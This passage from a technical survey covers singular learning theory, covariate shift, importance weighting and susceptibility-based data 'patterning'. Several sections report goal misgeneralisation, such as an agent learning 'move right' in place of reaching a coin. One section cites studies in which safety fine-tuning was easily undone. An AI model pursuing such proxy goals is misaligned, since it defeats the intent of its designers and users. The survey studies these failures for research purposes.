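This is 0.005 at s = 0.1, 0.12 at s = 0.5 and 1.24 at s = 3. Even if the true v were 0, the centre of the prior, the error at (1, −1) would be 0.216, because the learner would still give too much probability to other values of v. Goal misgeneralisation is a similar problem, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only on training inputs, so the training data can't distinguish two goals that differ on later inputs.

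Two inputs are seldom exactly equal in real data. Suppose instead that x₁ = z + δe and x₂ = z − δe, where z is standard normal and e is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example then gives δ² units of Fisher information about v. The table shows the average error at (1, −1).

| n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.383 | 0.380 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.383 | 0.22 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.383 | 0.0049 | 0.00005 |

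For any δ above zero, the model is regular and λ is 1. But with δ = 0.01, a learner with 100 examples predicts almost as badly at (1, −1) as one with δ = 0. The error starts to fall substantially only when nδ², the total information about v, reaches about 1. The volume law for very small ε correctly identifies which differences the data will eventually resolve, but not whether the available data have resolved them.

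### Weighting the training examples

If the test inputs occur in training but with different frequencies, one remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio r(x). The average weighted loss over the training distribution equals the average unweighted loss over the test distribution, because r(x) · q_train(x) = q_test(x).

Weighting matters most when the model cannot represent the true distribution, because the best parameter then depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose the true output is x² plus noise of variance 1, and the model is a line y = wx. In training, x is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. At test time the probabilities are reversed. The best slope is 1.31 for the training distribution and 1.97 for the test distribution. An unweighted learner converges to 1.31, and its log loss on test data stays 0.82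 above that of the best line. The learner converges to 1.97 if examples with x = 1 get weight 1/9 and those with x = 2 get weight 9.

If the true output is x, the model contains the true function, and both learners converge to the correct slope. Weighting is then harmful because the weighted learner relies mainly on the few examples with x = 2, which gives its slope error about three times the variance. Weighting therefore helps only if the bias from an inadequate model is worse than the added noise.

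*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) answers the objection that a sufficiently complex model makes weighting unnecessary by arguing that excessively complex models have a large variance, so a suitable complexity must still be chosen. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose it, is heavily biased under covariate shift. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) corrects this bias by multiplying the loss on each left-out example by its density ratio.

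### An information criterion for the test distribution

WAIC is also an estimate for the training distribution. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, extend it to weighted learning. They consider a posterior in which each example's log likelihood has weight r(xᵢ)^α:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp( Σᵢ r(xᵢ)^α · log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) )

Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary posterior, and α = 1 gives full importance weighting. Values in between accept some bias in exchange for less variance. To choose α, Iba and Yano estimate the test loss with the posterior covariance information criterion (PCIC):

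PCIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · log( posterior average of p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) ) + (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ)^(1+α) · ( posterior variance of log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) )

The first sum is the weighted training loss, which underestimates the test loss, and the second corrects for this. Removing example i from the training set would divide the posterior density by exp(r(xᵢ)^α · log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)). To first order, this lowers the posterior average of log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) by its posterior covariance with that exponent, which is r(xᵢ)^α times its posterior variance. Weighting this correction by r(xᵢ) gives the second sum. If r is 1 everywhere, PCIC equals WAIC.

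Iba and Yano prove that the averages of PCIC and of the test loss differ by o(1/n), for both regular and singular models. They adapt Watanabe's proof for WAIC, which involves one Gaussian fluctuation because WAIC uses the same log likelihood for training and evaluation. With weights, training and evaluation have different fluctuations, so the adapted proof uses an identity for two correlated Gaussian variables. The theorem still assumes i.i.d. training examples, so it relaxes only the requirement that the test inputs follow the training distribution.

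They tested the criterion on a wave-shaped true function, sinc(x), with noise of standard deviation 0.25. They drew 50 training inputs from a standard normal distribution and 50 test inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. In the first experiment, they fitted a straight line with values of α up to 2. PCIC stayed close to the measured test loss, but unweighted WAIC did not follow the changes in that loss.

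In the second experiment, the model was a singular network with a single ReLU unit and four parameters. Samples from its posterior were clearly not Gaussian. Iba and Yano used PCIC and WAIC separately to choose α from 0, 0.5 and 1. Choosing by PCIC gave test losses very close to the lowest attainable, and closer than choosing by WAIC did. The experiment supports using PCIC in singular models, but the conditions were favourable because the network had one input, the density ratio never exceeded 3.8, and Iba and Yano knew the ratio exactly.

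### Why weighting needs a known ratio and overlapping inputs

In practice, the ratio has to be estimated from a sample of test inputs, which need no labels. A common method, described in lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, then convert its probabilities into weights. With equal numbers of each, if the classifier gives an input a 0.9 probability of coming from the test set, the estimated ratio for that input is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

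An error in the estimated ratio does not disappear as the training set grows. If the learner uses weights r̂(x) instead of r(x), it minimises the loss for a distribution proportional to r̂(x) · q_train(x), which is not the test distribution. PCIC and weighted cross-validation then estimate the loss for that wrong distribution. The ratio cannot be estimated without any test inputs.

The second requirement is overlap, meaning that training inputs must also occur in every region where test inputs occur. In the two-weight regression, x₁ equals x₂ in every training example, so reweighting the examples provides no evidence about v. A weighted average over training examples omits inputs like (1, −1), so PCIC can look excellent while the error there remains 0.383.

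Even when the distributions overlap everywhere, the weights can vary too much to be useful. If training inputs are standard normal and test inputs are normal with the same variance but mean μ, the average squared weight is exp(μ²). Dividing the number of training examples by this average gives roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. With μ = 2, 10,000 examples are about as informative as 180 equally weighted ones, and with μ = 3, about as informative as one. For independent inputs, the average squared weights multiply, so moving the mean of each of ten inputs by one standard deviation gives an average squared weight of about 22,000.

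*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) measures shifts with entropic optimal transport, a smoothed version of the cost of moving one distribution's mass until it matches the other. Its bound covers changes in both the inputs and the rule linking them to outputs, and it can be estimated from finite samples. Transport costs can be finite even when the distributions do not overlap. But unlike density ratios, they can bound error only if there is some limit on how fast the loss can change from one input to another.

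### A bound for arbitrary inputs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, takes a different approach and makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. AIT is algorithmic information theory, which studies prediction with all possible programs and does not need i.i.d. data. Bushnaq considers a Bayesian learner that predicts yes-or-no labels with a network and has a uniform prior over a bounded set of parameters. For any reference parameter w* and any tolerance ε,

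(learner's total expected loss on N examples) ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + (total expected loss of w*)

with losses in bits. C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the prior probability of drawing a parameter whose log probabilities are within ε of those of w* at every possible input.

The proof writes the learner's total loss as a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of an integral over all parameters. Keeping only the parameters close to w* makes the integral smaller and the resulting loss larger. On any example, the loss of each of these parameters exceeds that of w* by at most ε, which gives the bound. The argument does not use the distribution of the inputs.

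C(w*, ε) resembles −log₂ Vol(ε), but K averages the errors over training inputs, while Bushnaq's region requires agreement on every input. Bushnaq attributes the difference to bounding error in general instead of only on the training distribution. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can reduce the difference. Bushnaq leaves open whether C(w*, ε) follows a power law like that of Vol(ε) in networks.

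In a simple case such as logistic regression with d weights and bounded inputs, log probabilities change in proportion to the distance from w*, whereas K grows as the square of that distance. The region in Bushnaq's bound therefore has a volume of order ε^d, compared with ε^(d/2) for the usual region. With ε = 1/N, the penalty is about d log N instead of (d/2) log N, so the leading term doubles when the bound must hold for any sequence of inputs.

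The bound applies to a learner that receives the correct answer after every prediction and keeps updating, including after the shift. Suppose the two-weight learner, after long training on x₁ = x₂, is given 1,000 inputs equal to (1, −1). If it receives each answer and updates, the excess loss averages 0.383 nats on the first input and shrinks on later ones, for a total of 3.6 nats. If its posterior stays fixed after training, the excess loss is 0.383 nats on every input, for a total of 383 nats. The bound does not limit this second total, which is the relevant one for a network that receives no feedback once it is in use.

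## Which of several equally good solutions is chosen, and how it behaves on new inputs

Without feedback, a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on the solution training reached. The training data often don't determine that solution, because two rules can agree on every training input and disagree elsewhere. Researchers call this underspecification. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that singular learning theory can help with this, even though the λ/n law covers only the training distribution. The theory also describes which solutions the posterior prefers, and a solution determines the network's output on every input, including new ones.

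They argue that the training data shape the geometry of the loss, the geometry influences which internal mechanism the network learns, and the mechanism determines how the network behaves on new inputs. A mechanism here is the algorithm that the weights carry out, such as the induction circuit described earlier. Current methods for making language models behave as intended, including fine-tuning on selected examples and training on human preferences, work mainly by changing the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that designers therefore need to understand how the data affect the geometry, the mechanism and the behavior.

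They also use the theory to warn about shortcuts. Suppose that a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications make the intended behaviour the only one with the lowest expected loss. A shortcut that handles most of the training examples can still hold most of the posterior if its λ is low enough, because the posterior favours regions where nL + λ log n is low. With enough data, the intended behaviour will hold most of the posterior instead, but how much data that takes depends on differences in loss and λ that nobody can yet measure for such behaviours.

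### The coin game

Levine describes the standard example of such a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right instead of learning to reach the coin, which became clear when the coin was somewhere else. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but does not pursue the intended goal.

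A simple calculation shows how λ could affect the outcome. Replace the game with independent examples, each of which pairs a state with the correct move. Suppose that the proxy rule, "move right", has a λ lower by 10 than the intended rule, "reach the coin". Suppose also that the proxy costs one extra nat on a fraction ε of the examples, those in which the coin is elsewhere. To leading order, the posterior prefers the intended rule once

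nε > 10 log n

| Examples (n) | Smallest ε for the intended rule to win | Number of examples with a moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 0.92% | 92 |
| 100,000 | 0.12% | 115 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014% | 138 |

With 10,000 examples, the intended rule is more probable than the proxy only if the coin is elsewhere in more than about 0.9% of them. The number of such examples matters much more than their share, since a thousandfold increase in the total number of examples, n, only doubles the number required. If there are no such examples (ε = 0), the intended rule is never more probable, and the odds in favour of the proxy grow like n¹⁰.

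The difference of 10 in λ and the extra loss of one nat are both assumptions. With a one-nat difference, the intended rule gives the correct move about 2.7 times the probability that the proxy does. A proxy that ignores the coin and learns only how often "right" is correct would do worse. If the correct move is left whenever the coin is elsewhere, this proxy gives that move probability ε, and its average excess loss over a nearly certain intended rule is about ε log(1/ε) + ε. With 10,000 examples, about 12 moved coins are then enough for the posterior to favour the intended rule. The difference in λ could also have the opposite sign, in which case the posterior would favour the intended rule even at ε = 0.

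In the real game, the agent's moves also affect its data, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call a further challenge for their programme. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also connects the trade-off to goal misgeneralisation, since any finite training process may favour simpler but less aligned policies.

Another possible remedy is to change the training objective. Training usually maximises average reward, so a failure that occurs in 1% of levels has little effect on the objective. Minimax regret training instead minimises the largest gap, across levels, between the reward achieved and the best achievable reward, so a failure counts just as much when it is rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average, but not under the minimax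 objective. In grid-world experiments, standard training on randomised levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find a minimax policy.

### From training data to a preferred solution

The training data determine the geometry because K is defined as an average over the training distribution. But the theory predicts a choice between equally good solutions only if they differ in λ or multiplicity. In the earlier two-weight regression with x₁ = x₂, every pair of weights with the correct sum has λ = 1/2, and the geometry favours none of them, although they make different predictions at (1, −1).

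Even when they differ, the limiting formula may be inaccurate at realistic sample sizes. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that its errors can be very large in high-dimensional networks, possibly exponentially large in the number of parameters. In the coin calculation, λ gives the proxy an advantage of 92 nats at 10,000 examples. If the terms the formula neglects favoured the intended rule by as much, they would cancel this advantage.

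This applies to a trained network only if gradient descent favours the same solution as the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment, by Carroll and colleagues, in which training followed the predicted order. Transformers were trained on linear regression problems presented in the input. They first approached a solution that generalises across problems, then converged to one that memorises the training problems. The estimated λ was lower for the generalising solution. Here the low-λ solution is better suited to new problems, but in the coin calculation it is the shortcut, so a designer cannot tell from a low λ alone which kind of solution the network has found.

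### Low λ and simple functions

Joar Skalse (2023), in the forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a low λ need not mean a function that is simple in any useful sense. A low λ makes nearly optimal parameters plentiful, but which functions they express depends on the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. Skalse illustrates this with a model of polynomials in which the coefficients are products of different numbers of parameters:

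f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the only training example is (1, 1), the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse thinks the constant function 1 is the best guess but says x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

This particular claim is wrong. With one training input, K depends only on f(1), and at every exact fit f(1) has a nonzero first derivative with respect to at least one parameter, so all five solutions have λ = 1/2. If the inputs varied enough to identify the polynomial, λ would be 5/2 whichever of the five was the true function, and only the multiplicity would differ, from 7 for the constant to 11 for x⁴. Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the posterior may still lean towards x⁴ because a product of five numbers drawn from that prior is seldom close to 1, but this preference comes from the constant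 term of the free energy rather than from λ.

Skalse's general point is correct, however, and a model with three parameters demonstrates it. Let the inputs be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the true output be 1 plus noise of variance 1. The functions 1 and x² both fit perfectly. Consider the model

f(x) = a + bx² + a²d·x

for which K = ½(a + b − 1)² + ½a⁴d². Near the solution x², a is close to zero, so the factor a² suppresses the linear term and d is almost free. This lowers λ to 3/4, compared with 1 at the constant solution. Replacing a²d by b²d reverses the two values. The table gives the posterior's average prediction at the new input x = 2 after 10,000 examples, with a uniform prior on [−2, 2] for each parameter and without sampling noise.

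| Model | λ at f = 1 | λ at f = x² | Average prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + bx² + a²d·x | 1 | 3/4 | 3.96 |
| a + bx² + b²d·x | 3/4 | 1 | 1.04 |

The two models can express nearly the same functions, apart from limits on the size of the coefficients, and both fit the training data perfectly. The argument from geometry to behaviour works for this Bayesian learner because λ determines which function the posterior favours, and that function gives the prediction at x = 2. But the choice depends on how the linear term is parameterized, and λ is the same whether the designer wanted 1 or x².

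### Replies to Skalse

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts away from the parameter-function map, because λ depends on this map, the prior and the true distribution. The three-parameter example supports Foré, since changing only the map changes λ. It also supports Skalse's conclusion that one cannot infer from a low λ that a function is simple without further facts about the model.

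Another reply, apparently by Murfet, distinguishes λ from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify the function from scratch, whereas λ measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter within a particular model. The reply then separates two puzzles. The theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse agreed that separating these puzzles captures the criticism.

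The reply still sees some progress on the puzzle about neural networks. If one draws a single parameter from the posterior instead of averaging over it, the expected loss is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is the loss of the best parameter and ν is the singular fluctuation. The puzzle then becomes why all three quantities are low for networks trained on natural data.

Other commenters thought the polynomial did not represent neural networks well. A ReLU network with one input produces a chain of straight segments. When two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears, and the network can move the kink's hidden position without changing the function. The simpler function is therefore more degenerate. Similarly, a network with four hidden units has extra free directions in parameter space when three units are enough to represent the true function.

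Skalse accepts that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an extra assumption that does not follow from the theorems. The argument about spare units also depends on the assumption that small networks describe the world well.

Skalse's own explanation is that a function with a Kolmogorov complexity of C bits occupies roughly 2^(−C) of the volume of parameter space, and that gradient descent behaves approximately like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. Simple functions then dominate without any use of λ. But one commenter pointed out that such a volume bound holds for any simple parameter-function map, including polynomial models that generalise badly. The bound limits the volume of complex functions but doesn't guarantee that useful simple functions occupy much of the space.

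Even if λ reliably tracked simplicity, that would not show that the network had learned the intended function, because "move right" is arguably simpler than "reach the coin". Levine emphasises that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that matches it only on the training distribution.

### Low λ and readable mechanisms

Predicting behaviour from geometry also requires knowing which algorithm a low-λ region contains. Levine proposes addition modulo an odd number p as a test case, with the same kind of network as in the grokking study. Each hidden unit looks up one number for each of the two inputs and squares the sum of the two numbers. Some exact solutions have a readable form, in which each active unit's numbers follow a wave of a single frequency. Researchers found essentially this algorithm when they reverse-engineered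 trained networks.

It is not known whether low λ forces this form. Levine considers the exact solutions within a fixed ball around one of the readable solutions, and asks whether those with the smallest local λ all use a single frequency per unit, apart from units that contribute nothing. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden units. A proof would connect low λ to a mechanism that people can read from the weights, at least for this task, while a counterexample would show that a solution can be geometrically simple without being readable in this way.

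There is also limited evidence on how mechanisms behave after a shift. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that the structures responsible for alignment may be more fragile than those responsible for capabilities, and cite studies in which researchers easily undid safety fine-tuning. These studies show that the changes made by fine-tuning can be shallow, but they do not test whether λ predicts which structures are fragile.

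### Predicting the agent's choice

Levine also turns the coin game into a mathematical problem. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play in a one-dimensional version of the game, where the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over random initial weights, that the trained network follows the proxy in a state where "move right" and "go to the coin" require different moves. This probability may depend on ε, the network's width and how the inputs encode the state. Because the network imitates optimal play, its own mistakes do not affect its training data.

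Levine reports a theorem that, for linear policies, the outcome depends on the input encoding, not on the initial weights. We can see why in a policy with two inputs. The first is always 1, and the second is s if the coin is to the right and −s if it is to the left. The agent moves right if its score, the weighted sum of the inputs, is positive.

Suppose the coin is always on the right in training. Every example then has inputs (1, s), and each step of gradient descent on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of (1, s) to the weights. Once these multiples add up to T, the score for a coin on the left is

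(initial score) + T(1 − s²)

T grows without limit as training continues, so the sign of 1 − s² eventually determines which way the agent moves. It moves right and misses the coin when s = 1/2, but moves left and reaches it when s = 2. Rescaling one input therefore changes the learned goal, even though the agent makes no mistakes on the training distribution in either case.

A Bayesian learner with a standard normal prior on the weights has the same preference, because its average weights are also a positive multiple of (1, s). This preference comes from the prior, since the training loss depends only on w₁ + s·w₂ and so does not distinguish between the two rules.

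If some training examples have the coin on the left, the loss can approach zero only when s·w₂ is greater than |w₁|, which makes the agent follow the coin in both directions. Gradient descent eventually reaches such weights for any ε above zero, so with enough training this linear policy has no threshold like the 0.9% in the earlier calculation.

Levine notes that the standard infinite-width limits of neural networks follow the linear result under their convergence conditions. For finite-width networks, the answer is unknown at every ε, including zero, even when the width is two. Nobody can yet derive which of the two goals the agent will choose in this simplified game, let alone in a large network.

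### Rankings under corrupted images

A more practical approach is to look for measurements on ordinary data that indicate which networks will cope with altered inputs. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested many such measures in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, using three convolutional architectures, which are designed for images. They trained networks with different settings on the CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested them on corrupted versions and on sequences of slightly perturbed images. The task and the labels stayed the same.

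They first compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the networks' generalisation gaps, varying one training setting at a time. Measures that predicted well on ordinary test images did not reliably do so on corrupted ones, and some weak predictors on ordinary images did better on corrupted ones. How well the measures predicted also depended on which setting varied. For one architecture, many measures ranked networks no better than chance when the learning rate varied, but did better when the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, varied.

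Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. They scored each choice by the gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on the altered images, scaled so that the best candidate scored 0 and the worst scored 1.

| Rule for choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.132 |
| Smallest response of the loss to input changes | 0.135 |
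| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 |
| Highest accuracy on ordinary validation images | 0.178 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Lowest loss on ordinary validation images | 0.435 |

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The best rules clearly beat random choice, but their uncertainty intervals overlap validation accuracy's. Information criteria, a family that includes WAIC, averaged 0.242. The scores apply only to networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a cutoff the researchers did not set in advance. A small gap also does not guarantee high accuracy, because a network can do poorly on both the training images and the altered ones.

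Nakai and colleagues do not discuss the learning coefficient, λ, and the good results for sharpness do not carry over to it, because λ does not depend on how steep a valley is. Corrupting the images tests whether a network still recognises the same objects, whereas moving the coin separates two goals that training never distinguished.

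## How learned solutions respond to small changes in the data

The effect of a large change in a network's training data is hard to predict, but for a small change, a formula gives the first-order effect on any posterior average, using only samples from the posterior for the original data. Physicists describe a material's response to a weak magnetic field in the same way and call it a susceptibility. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the parts of a language model in *Structural Inference*.

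### The response as a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ another distribution. Replacing a share h of the training data gives the mixture

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

The expected loss is an average over the data, so it becomes L(w) + h · ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the expected loss of w on q′ minus its expected loss on q. Baker and colleagues need a posterior they can differentiate, so they define it using this expected loss instead of the loss on a particular sample. Its density is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nβ(L(w) + hΔL(w))), where β is again the inverse temperature.

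Let ψ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights. Its posterior average is

⟨ψ⟩_h = ∫ ψ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) dw / ∫ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) dw

At h = 0, differentiating the numerator gives −nβ⟨ψΔL⟩, and differentiating the denominator gives +nβ⟨ψ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together they make

d⟨ψ⟩/dh = −nβ · Cov(ψ, ΔL)

where the covariance is taken over the original posterior. Baker and colleagues divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as χ = −Cov(ψ, ΔL). The minus sign appears because adding data from q′ takes probability away from parameters that predict q′ badly. If those parameters tend to have high values of ψ, the average of ψ falls.

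For a line through the origin with true slope 1, inputs of 1 or −1, a flat prior and β = 1, the posterior for the slope w has mean 1 and variance 1/n. If the new data have slope 2 and inputs of 3 or −3, ΔL is −9(w − 1) + 4(w − 1)² plus a constant, and its covariance with w is −9/n. The mean slope therefore increases at a rate of 9 per unit of h.

| Share of new data (h) | Slope from the formula | Exact slope |
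|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.083 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.9 |

If the new data have the larger inputs but still have slope 1, the change is a pure covariate shift. The covariance with w is then zero, so the mean slope stays at 1, but the variance of w falls from 1/n to about 0.92/n at h = 1%.

The distribution q′ can also consist of a single example z. If ℓ_z(w) is the log loss on z, the susceptibility is −Cov(ψ, ℓ_z − L). Averaging these susceptibilities over the examples in any q′ gives the response to q′. If ψ is the loss on a test example, the susceptibility to z is a Bayesian version of the influence function, an older tool for tracing predictions back to training examples.

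### Measuring the response of part of a network

Baker and colleagues study one component of a network, such as an attention head (which moves information between positions in a text), by letting ψ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights move away from the trained parameter w*. The average of this ψ is proportional to an estimate of the component's local learning coefficient, so the susceptibility is closely related to how fast that estimate changes with the data.

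For a component C and a token z, the estimate requires two runs of the Langevin sampler near w*:

1. In the first run, move only the weights of C. At each draw, record the rise in training loss, R, and the difference D between the loss on z and the average training loss.
2. In the second run, move all the weights and record D again.
3. Subtract the average of R · D in the first run from the product of the average R in the first run and the average D in the second.

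If the result is negative after subtracting the component's average over all tokens, disturbances of C that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on z. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that C helps predict z, and a positive result as a sign that C works against that prediction.

They name sampling quality as the method's main limitation. They set nβ = 30 and the strength of the pull towards w* to γ = 300, so the data constrain a direction more than the pull does only if its curvature exceeds 10. The covariance formula still holds for this localised posterior, but in flatter directions the draws are mostly random disturbances around w*. The method is also expensive, at about $2,000 to measure every attention head at one checkpoint of a language model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

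### Patterns in language models

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the 3-million-parameter language model from the study of training stages. The model has two layers of eight attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen kinds of text, such as code, patents and legal opinions, and measured every head's susceptibility to each token. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these responses varied.

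The first component, in which all heads responded alike, explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separated the starts of words from their endings. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. It was positive for the five heads that earlier work had linked to the circuit and negative for the other eleven. The same pattern appeared in three more networks trained from different random starting points. The susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the effect of disabling a head, so they measure something different.

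Baker and colleagues compared the average response to single tokens with the response to whole data sets mixed in at 10%. The correlation was 0.96, and the slope was 9.8, while the definition implies 10. The estimates are consistent with each other, but the comparison does not test whether a network retrained on the mixture would change as predicted.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same network through training. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction circuit forms, the second component's share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. They also found a previously unnoticed group of tokens, spaces that follow other spaces, arranged by the length of the run. This suggests that the network counts spaces, though they have not found the mechanism.

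Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. The clusters reflect a token's role as well as its identity. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature found in a related model by sparse autoencoders, a standard method for finding patterns in a network's activations. The 510 clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling is harder in those models and their responses are more diffuse.

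### Networks trained on physical data

Physical data often come with a natural quantity to vary. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 14.8 million parameters to predict, one at a time, the sites of 16-by-16 grids, where each site is either occupied or empty. They kept only grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top, which physicists call percolation. The occupation probability varied from 0.35 to 0.6.

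Most sites don't affect whether a path exists, so Hitchcock and colleagues isolated the contribution of critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible. The contribution of these sites to the susceptibility was positive at every occupation probability and largest at low probabilities. They concluded that a network learns more about percolation from sparse grids than from dense ones. To test this, they retrained the network on data biased towards sparse or dense grids and had each version complete half-finished grids. Networks trained on sparser grids learned to build connected paths sooner than those trained on denser grids. There had been no sign of this result in the loss or the size of its gradient.

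Their second network had 433,000 parameters and predicted the motion of 64 colliding particles in a box. This system has no natural quantity to vary, so they weighted each state x by exp(h · T(x)), where T(x) is the total force of its collisions. The susceptibility is then

χ = −Cov_w( ψ(w), Cov_x(T(x), ℓ_x(w)) )

with the outer covariance over the posterior and the inner one over the data. For the attention heads, χ changed from positive to negative just as the loss on colliding particles dropped sharply. For the whole network it stayed flat, so the signal depended on knowing which component to examine.

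### Choosing data to produce a structure

*Patterning* reverses the calculation. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each quantity of interest and a column for each training example. To first order, changing the examples' weights by dh changes the posterior averages by dμ = χ dh, ignoring constant factors. To produce a wanted change dμ, the paper uses the smallest suitable change in the weights:

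dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that are not square. For example, suppose that a single quantity responds to three training examples with susceptibilities 2, 1 and −1. To raise it by 0.06, the rule adds 0.02 to the first example's weight and 0.01 to the second's, and takes 0.01 from the third's.

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. Wang and Murfet took the tokens with strongly negative scores on the second component, multiplied their loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks with each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made it form earlier, and networks trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of one or two. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network.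 A simple filter for repeated sequences might have had a similar effect, but none of the four settings used one.

### Two rules that fit the same data

The second experiment has the same structure as the coin game. A network is trained to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training set of 200,000 strings leaves out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit all the training data. The Nested rule checks the nesting, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the two totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

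Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of λ̂, the estimated local learning coefficient, to 1,024 training strings in networks that had learned each rule. Strings they call "almost nested" raised λ̂ for Nested much more than for Equal-Count. An example is "(())))", a correctly nested string followed by two surplus closing parentheses. Counting is enough to reject it, but it follows the nesting rule until the last two characters. "Almost equal" strings, whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, seemed to raise λ̂ for Equal-Count. Both rules correctly reject both types.

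They then trained 100 new networks on the original data and 100 on each of two modified sets, which contained more strings of one type.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both changes moved the networks in the predicted direction, even though the two rules agree on every training example. However, the second worked for an unexpected reason. The extra strings lowered λ̂ for both rules, and more so for Nested, instead of raising it for Equal-Count. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

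The paper's explanation in terms of λ also needs a correction. Both types of string already occurred in the original data, and if both rules fit every string exactly, changing the input frequencies within fixed limits does not change λ. It can still change the estimate λ̂, which depends on curvature. At the settings used here (nβ = 100, γ = 500), doubling the curvature in one direction from 5 to 10 raises that direction's contribution to λ̂ from 0.25 to 0.33. The same doubling raises the constant term of the free energy by ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats. This still moves the posterior towards the other rule, but the effect does not grow with n as the effect of a difference in λ would.

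Wang and Murfet found the useful strings by comparing the three networks that did best on the omitted strings with the three that did worst. The method therefore required examples of both solutions and a test that separates them, which a designer won't have if they haven't noticed that a network could learn the wrong goal.

### Reducing bias in a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* applies the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model that tends to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias. The correct answer has the richer style in its Easy part, and the wrong answer does in its Hard part. The researchers computed training-pair weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, then retrained the model. One version of the target used the benchmark's three parts, and another split each part by subject, giving fifteen quantities.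 The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

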